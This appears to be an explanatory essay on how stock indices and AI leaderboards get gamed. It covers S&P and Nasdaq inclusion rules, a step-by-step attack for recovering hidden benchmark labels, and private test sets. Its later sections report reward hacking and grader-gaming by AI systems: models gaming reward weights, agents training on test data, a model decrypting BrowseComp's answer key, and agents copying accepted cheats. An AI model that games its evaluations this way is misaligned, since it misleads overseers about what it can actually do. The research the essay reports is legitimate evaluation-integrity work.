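Wei (2026), in *Can companies buy their way into the S&P 500?*, also disputes the defence that a rating helps the committee by revealing useful information about a company's finances. He argues that such information could just as easily lower a company's chances as raise them. He adds that companies the committee chose at its discretion, including recent buyers of ratings, did no better afterwards than companies that entered by the rules or qualified but were passed over. If the committee were using its discretion to pick stronger companies, some advantage should appear. The 2022 version of the paper reported that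 the finances of discretionary additions deteriorated relative to those of rule-based ones.

Joining the index has raised share prices only slightly in recent years, so it is less obvious why a company would pay. Many companies near the boundary come from the MidCap 400, and stocks that moved up from there lost value on average in the 2010s. Managers may want the prestige of membership, or may expect a price gain that no longer exists. Joining was also worth far more in earlier decades.

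The journal *Management Science* has since accepted the study under a more cautious title, *Credit Rating Purchases and S&P 500 Index Membership Decisions*. According to the abstract, the patterns "raise concerns over potential governance issues". In Wei's summary, companies behave as if membership might be for sale, whether or not it is. The evidence for that claim is stronger than the evidence that S&P sells places.

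### New rules for giant newcomers

In 2026, index operators had to decide how soon to admit very large companies that were about to go public. The most prominent was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which planned to list at a value of about $1.75 trillion. The existing rules would have kept some of the country's largest companies out of the main indices for months.

| Index | Earlier wait after listing | Wait for very large companies since 2026 |
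|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | At least 3 months | 15 trading days |
| Russell US indices | Until the next quarterly update | 5 trading days |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | 12 months |

Nasdaq's rule, in force since 1 May, applies to newcomers that would rank among the 40 largest members of the Nasdaq-100. Nasdaq also dropped its requirement that at least 10% of a company's shares be available to the public. Nasdaq counts at most three times the number of available shares to limit the weight of a company that sells only a small part of its shares.

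Even with that limit, index funds are forced to buy a lot. Suppose they hold 2% of every member company whose shares all trade freely. If another company offers only 4% of its shares, the funds must hold 2% of three times that amount, which is 6% of the shares actually for sale.

SpaceX had a direct interest in these changes. The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's advisers had approached Nasdaq and other index providers about faster entry. According to The Rio Times, SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the Nasdaq-100 a condition for listing on Nasdaq instead of the New York Stock Exchange. Nasdaq had a commercial reason to agree, because its exchange competes for listings and its index admits only companies listed on that exchange.

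Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June and entered the index under the new rule, with a weight that J.P. Morgan estimated at about 1.3%.

None of this proves that Nasdaq changed its rule as a favor. An index of the largest companies on an exchange is less useful if it omits one of the very largest, and Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026) reported that Nasdaq said asset managers "were mostly supportive". FTSE Russell, which does not run the exchange that SpaceX chose, made a similar change. FTSE Russell (2026) says in a Q&A that its clients asked for a fast-entry rule because they expected several very large listings. Investment Executive's *FTSE Russell to shake things up in upcoming reconstitution* puts the minimum size at $17.5 billion, so the rule covers many companies besides SpaceX.

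In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) proposed similar changes to the S&P 500. It proposed to halve the waiting period to six months and to exempt any company at least as large as the 100th largest in its total market index from two requirements, recent profits and having at least 10% of shares available to the public. After hearing from investors and others, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three proposals on 4 June. It decided that it should not grant exceptions "solely based on market capitalization" and that the existing rules already gave the index broad coverage of the market.

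It did relax the rule on available shares for its total market indices, which are meant to cover nearly the whole market. A company can now qualify if the shares it offers are worth at least a tenth of the total value of the 100th largest company. That company was worth $112 billion at the end of 2025, which puts the threshold at $11.2 billion. A trillion-dollar company that offers 4% of its shares, worth $40 billion, would fail the 10% test but pass this one.

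Traders can anticipate a published rule, and companies can try to influence a committee that has discretion. The events of 2026 make this distinction less clear, because people write the rules and companies can approach them before a change. The Nasdaq-100's entry rule leaves little to judgment once it is in force, but Nasdaq used its judgment when it decided that 15 days was long enough. Operators of AI indices use similar judgment each time they revise their components. The S&P 500 committee has discretion over every addition, but in this case its operator kept to the written criteria. Public consultation probably helps, because it forces an operator to state its reasons and lets people the change would hurt object before it takes effect.

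### Where the comparison with AI fails

When a stock joins an index, its price rises because funds that track the index have to buy it, even though the company's business hasn't improved. Nobody has to use an AI model because it enters or tops a leaderboard, though a high rank may attract users and investors.

AI developers can directly change their leaderboard results, because they train the models that take the tests and may choose which variants to submit. Companies have much less control over their place in the Russell ranking. To rise, a company needs investors to value it more highly, and they risk their own money when they do. It can mislead investors, but it doesn't set its own share price. Traders in the Russell stocks mostly predict a ranking they can't change. The shrinking gain from joining the S&P 500 therefore gives no reason to expect that developers will find it harder to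 raise their scores.

Stock indices also differ from leaderboards in who profits. When a stock joins an index, much of the gain goes to traders who bought it early, and they compete with one another. Any investor who thinks the price has risen too far can sell to the index funds, which brings the price down. This competition reduced the average gain on joining the S&P 500 from 7.4% to under 1% while the funds grew.

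Traders cannot bet on a fall in an overrated AI model's score, as short sellers bet against a stock. An outsider who discovers that a score is inflated and publishes this may win some attention, but has to pay for the tests and earns nothing from the correction. Rival developers have a motive to expose inflated scores, but they can also respond by inflating their own.

Even where correcting a price was profitable, the correction took a long time. S&P 500 membership has been changing since 1957, and researchers described the price effect in 1986, but the average gain didn't disappear until the 2010s. Greenwood and Sammon say they can't explain why the market took so long.

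## Can secrecy keep the rule from being learned?

An operator could make its scoring rules harder to exploit by hiding the weights, the test questions, the correct answers or all three. But a leaderboard has to publish scores, and developers can use them to infer something about what is hidden.

Hidden weights are the easiest to recover. Suppose an index has two components with secret weights, and a model that scores 80 on the first and 40 on the second gets an index score of 70. The first component's weight $w$ then satisfies $80w + 40(1-w) = 70$, so it is 75%. If the operator rounds the index to a whole number, the weight must still be between about 74% and 76%. With nine components, the scores of eight models are enough to recover the weights, apart from rounding error, as long as the models have different strengths. The operator can prevent this only by hiding the component scores as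 well, but then readers can't see what each model is good at.

### Recovering hidden answers from scores

Hidden answers are better protected, but anyone who can submit often enough can recover part of them too. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions on platforms such as Kaggle, where participants receive test items without the correct labels and submit their predictions. The platform scores each submission on some of the items for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for the final ranking.

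For yes-or-no labels, Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels.
2. Keep every list that scores at least 50%.
3. For each item, take the label that most of the kept lists chose, and submit the result.

The attacker kept only lists that beat chance on the scored items, and the vote adds up their small advantages. If the public score depends on $n$ labels, the final list beats 50% by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, with probability at least two thirds.

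Take 400 submissions and 4,000 labels. A random list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The better half of the lists get about 25 more than the average, so a kept list is right on any one label with a probability of 50.6%. A majority vote among 200 such lists is right about 57% of the time. The attacker can also use the worse half by reversing all their labels, which turns a list that scored 49% into one that scores 51%. With all 400 lists voting, the accuracy is roughly

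$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn} = 0.5 + 0.318 \times 0.316 \approx 0.60$$

An attacker who knows nothing therefore scores 60%. Simply picking the luckiest of the 400 random lists would give only about 52%.

In their experiment, Blum and Hardt used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the public score. The attacker doesn't need to know which ones count. The attacker's final list is still right only half the time on the other 8,000, so a final ranking on those labels exposes the attack, but the public leaderboard is wrong until then. Kaggle limited how often participants could submit and rounded its scores, but only to five decimal places. With 4,000 labels, the proof holds even if the reported scores are off by up to 1.6 percentage points, so such fine rounding gives no protection.

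The attack doesn't work directly on most AI indices. A random answer to a research problem in physics is almost never right, so random submissions would all score zero and reveal nothing. Artificial Analysis also runs the models itself, so a developer can't send in 400 lists of answers. But a developer can still learn something about the hidden test from every reported score, and a lot from many scores together.

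### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt propose a remedy called the Ladder. The operator chooses a step size $\eta$ and publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than $\eta$. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. With a step of 1 point and a previous best of 70, the leaderboard would show 70 for submissions that scored 69.2, 70.4 or 70.9, and 71 for a submission that scored 71.3.

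The random-label attacker needs to know which lists scored slightly above 50% and which slightly below, and the Ladder withholds this. The Ladder also limits how much anyone can learn. With a step of 1 point, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many lists it submits. This leaves few enough possible feedback histories for ordinary statistical bounds to cover every list a participant could end up submitting.

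Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score stays close to the true one. With high probability the error is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

This holds even if participants use all earlier feedback to choose each submission. Because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, going from 400 submissions to 40,000 changes the bound very little, whereas with ordinary scoring $\sqrt{k/n}$ would grow tenfold. They also prove that no method can reduce the error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.

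The Ladder's guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. For 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, Blum and Hardt's exact formula gives a bound on the error of about 21 percentage points with 95% confidence, even with the best choice of step. That is more than twice the 10 points that the random-label attack gains. The Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step by requiring each improvement to exceed its standard error. Under an attack adapted to the Ladder, this version's error was no larger than luck alone would produce.

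When applied to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle. Participants had hardly overfitted to the public labels, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

A participant with several accounts can get around the Ladder, since each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that with $M$ accounts, the operator needs on the order of $M/\varepsilon^3$ labels, apart from logarithmic factors, to keep the error within $\varepsilon$. Ten accounts require ten times as many labels as one, and halving the error requires eight times as many. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that keeps one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so it doesn't depend on who owns which account. On AI leaderboards,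 private variants like those on Chatbot Arena work like extra accounts.

The Ladder's central rule would also be a problem for an AI index, because a developer may release a model that is cheaper than its best one and scores lower, and customers want to know its score.

Even a perfect Ladder only stops participants from overfitting their submissions to one set of labels. It would still count a gain from practising a component's format as a real improvement, because that gain carries over to new tasks in the same format.

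### Private tests in the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis keeps test items secret and publishes the weights. In version 4.2 of its index, from September 2026, it doubled the weight on private tests from 20% to 40%. It said the change "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The weight rose to 45% three days later and to 60% in October.

The change limits what a developer can gain from public test items. Suppose a developer raises its model's score by 10 points on every public component, for example by training on the items, and gains nothing on the private ones. This would have added 8 index points under version 4.1 and 6 under version 4.2, and it adds 4 now.

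"Private" tests differ in how much they keep secret. In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis counted the physics test CritPt as private because its solutions were secret. When only the solutions are secret, a developer can't copy them but can still pay physicists to solve the problems. The index now uses a private subset of 40 problems.

Developers can also prepare for a private test if they know its form. Artificial Analysis publishes the instructions that models receive, the software that runs them and a sample of AA-Briefcase. For AA-Omniscience, it released a new public set of questions in October and adjusted it so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private questions. Outsiders can use this set to look for cheating, since a model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably trained on the public ones. But a developer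 can use the same set to work out how often its model should decline to answer, even though AA-Omniscience counts fully towards the private 60%.

The latest revision gives a rough indication of whether public items had helped some models more than others. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 as the private share rose from 45% to 60% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If open-weight developers had relied on public items, their models should trail most on the private tests. The scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top model in that group (although Moonshot had not yet released its weights), point the other way:

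| Component | Items | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | 31 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | 25 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Private | 61% | 45% | 16 |

These tests cover different subjects, and both public ones were new to the index, so the comparison can't rule out that Kimi had benefited from older public tests. But it does show that the wider gap can be explained without secrecy.

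### A simulated market with private tests

Operators can't easily observe how developers respond to secrecy, because nobody outside a company knows its true abilities or how it divides its training budget. Dave and colleagues therefore built a simulation of six fictional developers competing for 40 months. The simulation also includes 13 benchmarks, a regulator, investors, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. The developers' spending decisions are made by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

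Each developer has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools). Each benchmark measures a mixture of these abilities, and the developers can't see the exact proportions. They start with a roughly correct guess, based on the benchmark's public description, and improve it from their errors. Every month a developer uses its guess to predict its own score $\hat s$, compares this with the published score $s$, and changes the guessed share $\hat m_j$ of each ability $j$ by

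$$\Delta \hat m_j = \eta\,(s-\hat s)\,c_j$$

where $c_j$ is the developer's level in that ability and $\eta$, here a learning rate, is between 0.10 and 0.20. The simulation then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. A surprisingly high score therefore moves the guess towards the developer's strengths.

In an invented case with only two abilities, a developer has a level of 0.6 in reasoning and 0.3 in coding, and guesses that a benchmark tests them equally. It predicts a score of 0.45 but gets 0.54. With simple algebra, the developer could work out at once that reasoning makes up 80% of the benchmark. With $\eta = 0.15$, the simulated developer raises its guess for reasoning's share from 50% to just 50.2%. Real developers could learn much faster, although the simulated ones start so close to the truth that speed matters less.

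Dave and colleagues compared five degrees of secrecy:

| Condition | How the benchmarks score models |
|---|---|
| All public | On public items |
| Mixed | 8 benchmarks public, 3 partly private, 2 fully private |
| All partly private | On the private 30% of items, which test a slightly different mixture of abilities |
| All private | On private items only, with a more different mixture |
| Private, same mixture | With the delays and noise of private tests, but the same mixture as the public items |

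Private scores appear only every three months. The last condition separates the effect of delay and noise from the effect of a different mixture.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured the gap between a developer's published score and its customers' satisfaction, giving the most weight to customers who need what the benchmark tests. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap narrowed on 10 and widened on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gaps on these three widened in all ten runs with language models. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on 9 benchmarks and widened on 4. In the condition with the same mixture, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, which is close to chance, so delay and noise don't explain the result.

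In the Clinical Reasoning benchmark, for example, 65% of the score depends on knowledge and 20% on reasoning, according to its public description. Across all 13 benchmarks, reasoning counts for about 26% on average and knowledge for 16%, so the developers have put more effort into reasoning and are better at it. The private version of Clinical Reasoning moves some credit from knowledge to reasoning. If a developer's level is 0.8 in reasoning and 0.6 in knowledge (invented figures), moving 15 percentage points of credit raises its score by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 points out of 100. The developer's medical customers still get the same model, so the benchmark now overstates how useful the model is to them, even though nobody has trained on the benchmark's questions.

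Much of this follows from how Dave and colleagues built the simulation. They wrote the benchmarks' mixtures by hand, in both the public and the private versions, and defined satisfaction as a fixed function of true ability and customers' needs. In every run, they set benchmarks' influence on research at 80%. With a different opening set of benchmarks, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. If only customers with strong safety needs count, 4 of the 13 results change direction.

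More importantly, the simulated developers hardly changed their behavior in response to secrecy. In the runs with fixed rules, 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps came from grading the same abilities with a different mixture. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, any effect of secrecy on what developers trained for was too small to distinguish from zero. The simulation therefore provides little evidence on whether private tests discourage narrow training, which is their main purpose. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

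Private questions that differ in kind from the public description can reward the wrong ability, and operators can check for this risk. The matched public set for AA-Omniscience is some reassurance, but two sets of questions can have the same average scores and still test different mixtures of abilities.

### Public and hidden scores in a real competition

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge provides real data on how well public scores predict hidden ones. Teams improved AI agents that handle industrial maintenance, such as finding faults in cooling equipment. They could change how the agent planned its work in the planning track, and how it carried out a plan in the execution track. Each team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and could make up to 50 attempts.

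Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, compared each team's best public score with the same submission's score on hidden tasks:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.69 | −0.13 |

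In planning, the public ranking predicted the hidden ranking fairly well, though scores fell by 11 points on average. In execution, it did not predict the hidden ranking at all. The public leader dropped from 72.7 to 45.5, while two teams rose from 45.5 to 63.6.

Patel and colleagues go further than their data allow when they conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". With 13 submissions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. Each phase also had only 11 tasks, so one task is worth 9 points and the leader's 27-point fall amounts to three tasks.

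Teams may have fitted their agents to the public tasks, but two other explanations are just as plausible. The hidden tasks involved types of equipment that the public ones didn't, so an agent could fail on them because it lacked general ability. The organisers also chose each team's highest public score, so some of those scores were probably lucky. To separate these causes, an organiser would need a second hidden set with the same types of equipment as the public tasks.

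The public tasks were too coarse to rank the teams. In planning, a submission with only cosmetic changes to the organisers' template tied for first place with one whose prompt was almost twelve times as long.

Hidden tasks also protect a ranking only to the extent that they count towards it. In this competition the public score made up 60% of each track's result and the hidden score 30%. The Smart Maintenance Crew team won overall, although it scored 45.5 on the hidden tasks in each track. Team BlueCube finished fourth with hidden scores of 54.5 in planning and 63.6 in execution. If only hidden scores had counted, with the competition's weights of 40% for planning and 60% for execution, BlueCube would have beaten the winner by 60.0 to 45.5.

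### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders can't correct errors in a scoring rule they can't see. The remaining 10% of each AssetOpsBench result was supposed to come from a measure of semantic matching. The organisers had scored this measure from 0 to 1 and the others from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points. The right scale would have changed who finished first, second, third and fourth. The organisers noticed this only after the competition, when they analysed the formula and the separate scores. Patel and colleagues say that an audit before the competition would have caught it.

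Faulty questions are harder to find than faulty formulas, because an auditor needs to see the questions. Artificial Analysis corrected "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in AA-Omniscience when it revised the test in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test had been part of the index since January, and readers couldn't have found the errors in its private questions. Epoch AI repaired 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, another largely private test, which suggests that such errors can be common. A public test with that many errors would probably have drawn complaints sooner.

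This is a reason to keep the questions secret and publish everything else. Secret questions make it harder to train on the test. Hiding the formula gives little protection, because outsiders can work out the weights from published scores, and it would make mistakes like the one in AssetOpsBench harder to spot.

Secrecy also requires readers to trust whoever holds the questions. Artificial Analysis runs two of its own private tests, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of its index. Cognition and Zapier supply another 20%, so they know tasks that other companies don't. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when they sell services to the developers they test. They cite the AI Evaluator Forum's proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, which include rules on pay and on when evaluators should withdraw. Readers have to rely on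 such rules when a test is private, because they can't rerun it to check the evaluator's results as they could with a public test.

A private test becomes less private each time someone uses it. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the operator has to send the questions there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer complies. The answers stay secret, which helps most when the developer can't work them out from the questions.

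Even if a developer never looks at a private test's questions, it can use the scores to pick the luckiest of several variants to publish. The gain is larger when the test has fewer questions. If ten equally good variants could each solve 60% of problems like those in CritPt, though not the same ones, the highest scorer would get about 12 points too many on CritPt's 40 problems. That would add 1.2 points to its index score. On 3,000 questions, it would get only 1.4 points too many. The real gains would be smaller because variants of one model tend to solve the same problems.

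## Do trained systems learn the scoring rule themselves?

Developers can work out hidden weights from published scores, but an AI system can also adapt to a scoring rule without a developer planning it. Training may favor whichever part of a reward is easiest to earn, and an automated search keeps the settings that score best. A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested and try to satisfy the grader. Researchers have observed all three behaviors, mostly on single tests.

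### When one part of the reward is easy

Reinforcement learning often uses a reward that adds up several scores, much as an index does. Suppose a model earns 1 point for answering a mathematics problem correctly and 1 point for keeping the answer short. At first, 30% of its answers are correct and 10% are short enough, so it earns an average of 0.4 points per answer.

If the model gets better at algebra and answers 35% correctly, it earns 0.45. If it instead learns to stop early, so every answer is short but only 25% are correct, it earns 1.25. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward most, so the model learns to stop early. Even short nonsense would earn 1 point, more than 0.4.

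Halving the weight on length doesn't change this. The gain from stopping early drops from 0.85 to 0.40, which is still eight times the gain from better algebra. The two gains are equal only when the length point is worth about 0.11. As in the formula for a lab's effort, how hard a gain is to achieve matters as much as its weight.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like this example. The researchers trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The smallest model reached almost the full length score within about 100 of 500 training steps, while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight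 of 0.25.

Changing the rule worked better than changing the weight. When the model got the length point only for correct answers, short nonsense earned nothing. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME were:

| Reward | Training method | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Two separate points | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Two separate points | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
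| Length point only if correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length point only if correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the average total reward from each answer's total, then divides by the spread of the totals. The better of two answers gets the same rescaled score whether the totals are 0 and 2 or 0 and 1. Training therefore favors an answer that earns both points no more strongly than one that earns only the easy point. GDPO, the researchers' alternative, rescales each part of the reward before adding the parts together. With two separate points, accuracy held or rose on four other mathematics tests, so shorter answers reduced accuracy mainly on the hardest problems.

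Weights can have other unintended effects. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to describe business processes and gave one of three quality measures triple weight. One model did better on all three measures, including the favored one, when they were weighted equally. Another, Qwen2.5 14B, changed partly in line with the weights, but with side effects.

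Overlap between the parts also changes their effective weights, as it does in an index. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between the parts, the sum applies weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ to their independent components instead of the chosen $w$. If three parts are weighted equally and two of them have a correlation of 0.8, those two each have an effective weight of 1.34 and the third has 1. Correcting the weights did not improve accuracy on new problems. When two parts were nearly identical, the correction even drove down the one with less weight.

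### Rewards made of many criteria

Developers often use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that an AI grader checks, to train models for open-ended work. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated or graded. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a higher rubric score meant a better answer.

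Researchers used a strong grader to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, then asked three frontier models to compare its answers with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

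The weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At these weights, the gain added about 13 points out of 100, while failing every criterion of the second kind would have lowered the score by only about 4. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model with different weights, so they present this mechanism as likely but unproven.

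The problem was worse with a weak grader. In the medical runs graded by GPT-4o-mini, all three judges rejected 39% of newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% later. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Better grading therefore removes much of the problem, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

Weights can also change during training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$, where $P$ is how fully the model's best answers already satisfy that criterion. If two criteria start with equal weights, and one is 90% satisfied and the other 40%, the second gets 97% of their combined weight. One model trained this way passed 47.4% of hard criteria, compared with 39.2% under fixed weights, and its pass rate on easy criteria barely changed.

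In that experiment, fixed weights also improved the hard criteria more than the easy ones, because the easy ones were already near their maximum scores at the start. Training favors a component that is both easy to improve and far enough below its maximum to rise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes such a case, in which the reward combined correctness with points for good habits, such as avoiding redundant steps. It warns that "looking like a good agent is easier than being a right one".

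### Searching for a higher score

An automated search can cover whole programs and training recipes as well as prompts and tools. The deeper it searches, the more likely it is to find something that scores well for the wrong reason.

PostTrainBench gives an agent a small base model, 10 hours on one GPU and a single benchmark to improve. The original version by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, covered seven benchmarks and combined the results afterwards. It gave less weight to benchmarks on which ordinary training gains the most:

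$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average score of the versions that the models' own developers trained. The table applies this formula to the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6. The column for worked examples shows how the same base models score without training if their prompt contains a few solved examples.

| Component | Weight | Base models | With worked examples | After the agent's training | Index points gained by training |
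|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 5.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 22.5% | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics | 9.3% | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 1.9 |
| Health advice | 18.4% | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| Coding | 10.6% | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 1.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 22.6% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Creative writing | 9.0% | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.6 |

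Function calling, which means writing correct commands for software tools, had the smallest weight and produced the largest gain, about a third of the total. Outside function calling, the trained models scored slightly lower overall than untrained models that had seen a few examples, so much of the gain there may have come from learning the expected form of an answer.

Each run targeted one benchmark, so the agents didn't choose function calling because of the index. The result shows how an easy component can dominate an index even when its designers give it little weight. Narrow training also beat professional work on function calling, where one agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own general-purpose version. Some agents broke the rules by training on test data or submitting a ready-made model. When an AI judge caught this, the run received the base model's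 score.

Agents that share a search can also disclose their results selectively. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists cases in which agents privately ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. This is the same luckiest-of-N effect as on Chatbot Arena, but here the agents themselves produce it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a search of this kind with a single score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that a method closed. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried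 it on a production model. Some agents also found patterns in the tasks that gave the answers without the intended method, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

A search can overfit even without deliberate gaming. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, where agents enter past Kaggle competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its hidden test score, instead of the score that guided the search, would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the same validation data.

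### A search that reduced cheating

Some searches against a score end differently. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite another research agent's code for eight days. The search compared versions by their average score on a set of research tasks, which amounts to a small index with equal weights. Each version had access only to public scores while it worked, and the search selected versions using scores from hidden data.

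Seven of the 99 proposed rewrites set a new best, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Picking the best of many noisy results would produce some rise by luck, so the researchers also ran the final version on four outside benchmarks. It beat the starting version on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject the search did not include.

On a separate set of 38 programming cases, reward hacking fell from about 21 cases (55%) to 12 (32%), although the search never measured reward hacking. The researchers also report that the agent repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it. One plausible reason is that the search selected on data the working agent couldn't see, but the study didn't repeat the search without this separation to test this.

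### Working towards the grader

An agent can also adapt to a test while taking it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench, a later version of which is part of the Artificial Analysis index. The agent had to write a strong program for a game in which programs fight each other. It noticed that the grader ran many rounds against the same opponent, so it wrote a program that tried two strategies and kept the better one. The program suited the grader's fixed procedure and would probably have done worse against changing opponents.

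A high score doesn't prove that an agent intended to exploit anything. In another case from the same work, an agent read a chapter, stopped without writing the required summary and received full marks because of a grading error. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls such a result an "unearned pass" and uses "violation" only when there is evidence of deliberate exploitation. Benchmark weaknesses like this are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that a model with no relevant ability could score at or near 100% on every benchmark audited.

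The clearest case of a model recognising a named test involves BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model identified the test and obtained the protected answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that such recognition began only after about 30 million tokens of work.

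The effect on the score was tiny. A summary of Anthropic's findings, pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, counts two such runs among 1,266 problems. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions of all kinds in the model's system card. When it removed the leaks and reran those problems, 8 answers were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The case shows that a model can recognize a benchmark, but not that doing so changed this model's rank.

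### What agents learn from each other's grades

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how knowledge of a grader spreads. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents solved programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

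Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. One sentence about the scoring rule was enough to encourage cheating. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without seeing an example. In a second group, which saw an empty team record and was not given that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Agents in the second group also worked in teams rather than alone, but few agents who worked alone without the sentence cheated either.

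Agents copied a cheat less often when the record showed disapproval of it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown them went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still contains working code, so Vaid considers both that agents treat the accepted label as permission and that the code gives them a method.

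The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem and a blank team record. Of those whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

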